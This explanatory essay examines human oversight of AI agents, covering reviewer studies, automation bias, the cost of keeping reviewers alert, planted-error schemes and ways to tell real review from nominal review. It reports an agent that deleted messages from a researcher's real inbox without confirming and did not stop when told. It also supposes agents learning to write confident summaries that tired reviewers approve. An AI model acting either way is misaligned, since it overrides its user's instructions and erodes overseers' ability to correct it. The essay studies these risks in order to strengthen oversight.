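People can also read an agent's work carefully and still miss the error. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that browses the web and shows a record of its steps. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In one study, participants gave an AI agent several tasks and checked the results. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. Most often, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only half of the participants who got such an estimate noticed.

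Another study compared three ways of summarizing the agent's work. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between types of summary, so these differences are only suggestive. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, a form of automation bias in which people trust a result because the plan behind it seems sensible.

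The researchers then built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions and compared it with the original one. With the new interface, participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. The study's averages imply that this gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers, since participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface. Participants who missed an error were also more confident with the new interface, at 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale.

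These studies are small, but the conditions favored the reviewers. They had about five minutes per answer and knew that someone was watching, and half of the answers were wrong. A reviewer at work may have less time, and only one answer in a hundred may be wrong.

Reviewers don't always defer to AI. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) that when reviewers give AI predictions too little weight, they do so mainly because they overestimate their own judgment. A reviewer who tries less hard because the AI looks confident may still overrule a correct answer.

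### What it costs to keep a reviewer alert

As errors become rarer, a reviewer's effort changes the outcome less often. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with AI of different quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those whose AI was right only 75% of the time stayed more alert and improved with practice.

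A firm might try to solve this by paying for good results. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed in 2025 why this becomes expensive. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) includes that result as a special case of a broader model. The employer can see whether the final answer is right but not how hard the reviewer works, and can't fine the reviewer for mistakes.

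In a simplified version, the reviewer either checks carefully or approves everything. The AI errs with probability p, careful checking catches a share d of the errors, and the employer pays a reward R for each correct answer. A reviewer who approves everything still earns the reward whenever the AI is right. Careful checking raises the chance of earning it by only p × d. If careful checking costs the reviewer k in effort, it is worth the trouble only when

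k < p × d × R.

This is the firm's break-even rule for review, with the reviewer's reward in place of the firm's loss. The reward has to exceed k / (p × d), so the minimum reward doubles each time the AI's error rate halves.

Suppose the clerk catches 60% of errors when checking carefully, but would give up $1 to avoid checking a draft that way. Each error costs the shop $2,000.

| AI's error rate | Smallest reward per correct decision | Average reward paid per draft | Loss avoided per draft |
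|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $33 | $33 | $60 |
| 1% | $167 | $166 | $12 |
| 0.1% | $1,667 | $1,666 | $1.20 |

The effort is worth only $1, but the shop pays the reward on almost every draft, mostly for answers the AI got right by itself. The scheme could still pay for itself at a 5% error rate, but at 1% the shop would spend $166 to avoid losing $12.

According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational firm may delay the better AI, rely on AI alone and accept some failures, or choose less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. A firm under pressure to show a return is unlikely to choose less reliable AI, so it has another reason to drop the reviewer. It could also keep the reviewer without paying for vigilance, which would cost less but make the process look safer than it is.

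Yin and colleagues prove that no payment based only on accuracy avoids the problem, but their proven minimum rises much more slowly for complicated schemes than for a simple reward. When the error rate falls from 5% to 0.1%, the minimum for a simple reward rises fiftyfold, while the general minimum slightly more than doubles for a reviewer who doesn't mind risk. Reviewers may also check because they take pride in their work or fear being blamed.

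Many employers can also see more than the final answer. The refund shop has both the agent's draft and the clerk's decision, so it could pay the clerk only for confirmed corrections. At a 0.1% error rate, a $1,667 reward per correction would cost the shop an average of $1 per draft. But a clerk who handles 80 drafts a day would earn the reward only about once every 21 working days, so it would be a weak incentive to read the next draft carefully.

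Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying reviewers a bonus for correcting them. The firm could create these errors by altering correct drafts or reusing the agent's past mistakes. If 2% of the drafts contain planted errors, a bonus of about $83 is enough to make careful checking worthwhile for the clerk, who would earn it about once a day. The average cost is again $1 per draft, however accurate the AI becomes. The scheme works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones. Otherwise, they can check only the drafts that seem to contain planted errors and approve the rest.

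### Too little time and fading skill

A reviewer who wants to check may not have the time. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners, whose offices allow them fewer hours per application after a promotion. Promoted examiners searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. These were experienced people doing the same job, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the change.

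Hiring more reviewers helps for a while. If the work to review grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers halves each reviewer's load, but the load returns to its earlier level after about 2.6 years.

Loss of skill is slower and harder to fix. In a 2026 experiment, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterward, those who had used AI averaged about 50% and the others about 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding what is wrong with code, which is much of the work of reviewing AI-written code.

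The experiment measured how well people learned something new, not whether experts forget what they know, so it bears most directly on future reviewers, who may never acquire the skill. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter, since those who asked it for explanations did better than those who had it do the work.

Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews suggesting that experienced developers also take shortcuts. Some assumed that an agent would follow its plan exactly, or that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. These shortcuts save time and usually work, so developers have little chance to learn when they fail.

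### People who approve more and interrupt more

Approving without reading isn't always a sign of worse oversight. In a 2026 study of how people use Claude Code, Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users.

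An experienced user may have stopped approving each small step and started watching for signs that the work is going wrong. This could well be better oversight. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and makes one serious mistake. A user who approves every step may give each one a second or two, but if they let the agent run, they can spend the same few minutes on the three or four steps that could do real damage.

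Salerno and colleagues found signs of this kind of selection. In their survey, 69% of practitioners said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary. Of those asked about permission requests, 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain wider access, and 64% said they look harder at requests they didn't expect. But the respondents were describing their own habits, and they were volunteers recruited partly through social media.

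The interruptions may have other explanations. A user who no longer rejects a bad step when the agent asks for approval has to interrupt it later, so some interruptions replace rejections. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, or interrupt because they have changed their minds. Neither Anthropic's figures nor the survey's measure the share of serious mistakes that people caught.

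Interrupting also comes too late for some actions. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and did not stop when told to. Watching and interrupting works best where someone can undo the damage, as with most changes to code. A payment or a public post may still need approval beforehand.

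### Helping reviewers to keep reviewing

Mitchell and colleagues accept that people have to oversee agents, but object to how firms arrange that oversight. They say agents produce long records that nobody can follow, ask for approval constantly, and leave the user responsible for any mistakes.

They also warn of a feedback loop, though they have not measured it. If developers treat a user's approval as a sign of success when they train the next version of an agent, that version could learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve.

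One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned which search results to trust. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must follow as they happen. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. But the rise in interruptions suggests that people have already changed how they supervise agents, which weakens the argument about speed. Much of the evidence that agents damage their users' abilities still comes from self-reports, short studies and older kinds of automation.

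Their remedies don't depend on settling that dispute:

- Reviewers record their own judgment before they see the agent's, so that its answer doesn't sway them.
- They take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the underlying work without AI.
- Nobody reviews work that they benefit from approving, and firms drop output targets that discourage scrutiny. At the software company that told engineers to double their merged pull requests, silent approvals roughly doubled.
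- Firms plant known errors and respond to missed ones with a break, a rotation or retraining.

These remedies all cost money, which raises c in the break-even rule. Suppose they raise the cost of a review at the refund desk from $40 to $44 and bring the clerk's catch rate back up from 30% to 60%. At a 5% error rate, the check goes from losing $10 per draft to gaining $16. At a 1% error rate, it loses money with or without the remedies, so a firm that bears only its own losses still has no financial reason to keep it.

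### Telling real review from nominal review

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a human check by what reviewers do instead of what the procedure requires. If reviewers take time over approvals, and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes, the firm can say that a person approves each important action. If the records show that reviewers accept almost everything reflexively, the agent counts as more autonomous, even if the software still requires a click. The proposal is a working draft, but it would make it harder for a bank to present a formality as a safeguard.

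A firm already has the records for several such measures, although most of them can mislead.

| What to measure | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time per approval, compared with the item's length and difficulty | Time falls, or doesn't rise for harder items | Reviewers have become faster, or have better tools |
| Share of items edited or rejected | The share falls | The AI makes fewer errors |
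| Requests for more evidence | Reviewers stop asking, even when much is at stake | The AI supplies the evidence already |
| Planted errors caught | Reviewers miss more of them | The planted errors have become harder |
| Errors found when someone rechecks approved items | More errors turn up | The AI makes more errors |

The share rejected is probably the easiest to misread. In the earlier example, a clerk who catches 60% of 50 errors rejects 30 drafts a week. When the catch rate halves, the clerk rejects only 15, and it looks as if the agent has improved. Planted errors can separate the two explanations. If reviewers reject only drafts that are wrong, then

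AI's error rate = share rejected / catch rate on planted errors.

Suppose the clerk's rejection rate falls from 3% to 1.5%. If the clerk still catches 60% of planted errors, the agent's error rate has fallen from 5% to 2.5%, but if the clerk now catches 30%, it is still 5%.

If the shop plants errors in 2% of its 80 daily drafts, it needs about 31 working days to plant 50. If the clerk catches 30 of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%. That range is narrow enough to detect a collapse in attention but not a slow decline. The shop also has to intercept any planted error the clerk approves, or it will pay out a fake refund.

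Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure. A reviewer can leave a window open if the employer tracks review time, or move commas to meet a quota of edits. Planted errors are harder to game because the reviewer has to find them.

The firm should also test whether a rejection has any effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes a review that records a rejection from one that stops the action. The firm can find out which kind of review it has by rejecting a harmless action and seeing whether the agent carries it out anyway.

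If the catch rate is low, the firm can give some reviewers half as many items and compare their catch rate with that of the others. If it is much higher, the firm was overloading its reviewers, and it can decide whether the extra protection is worth the wages. If it isn't, the reviewers may lack the skill or evidence they need, and reading more slowly won't help.
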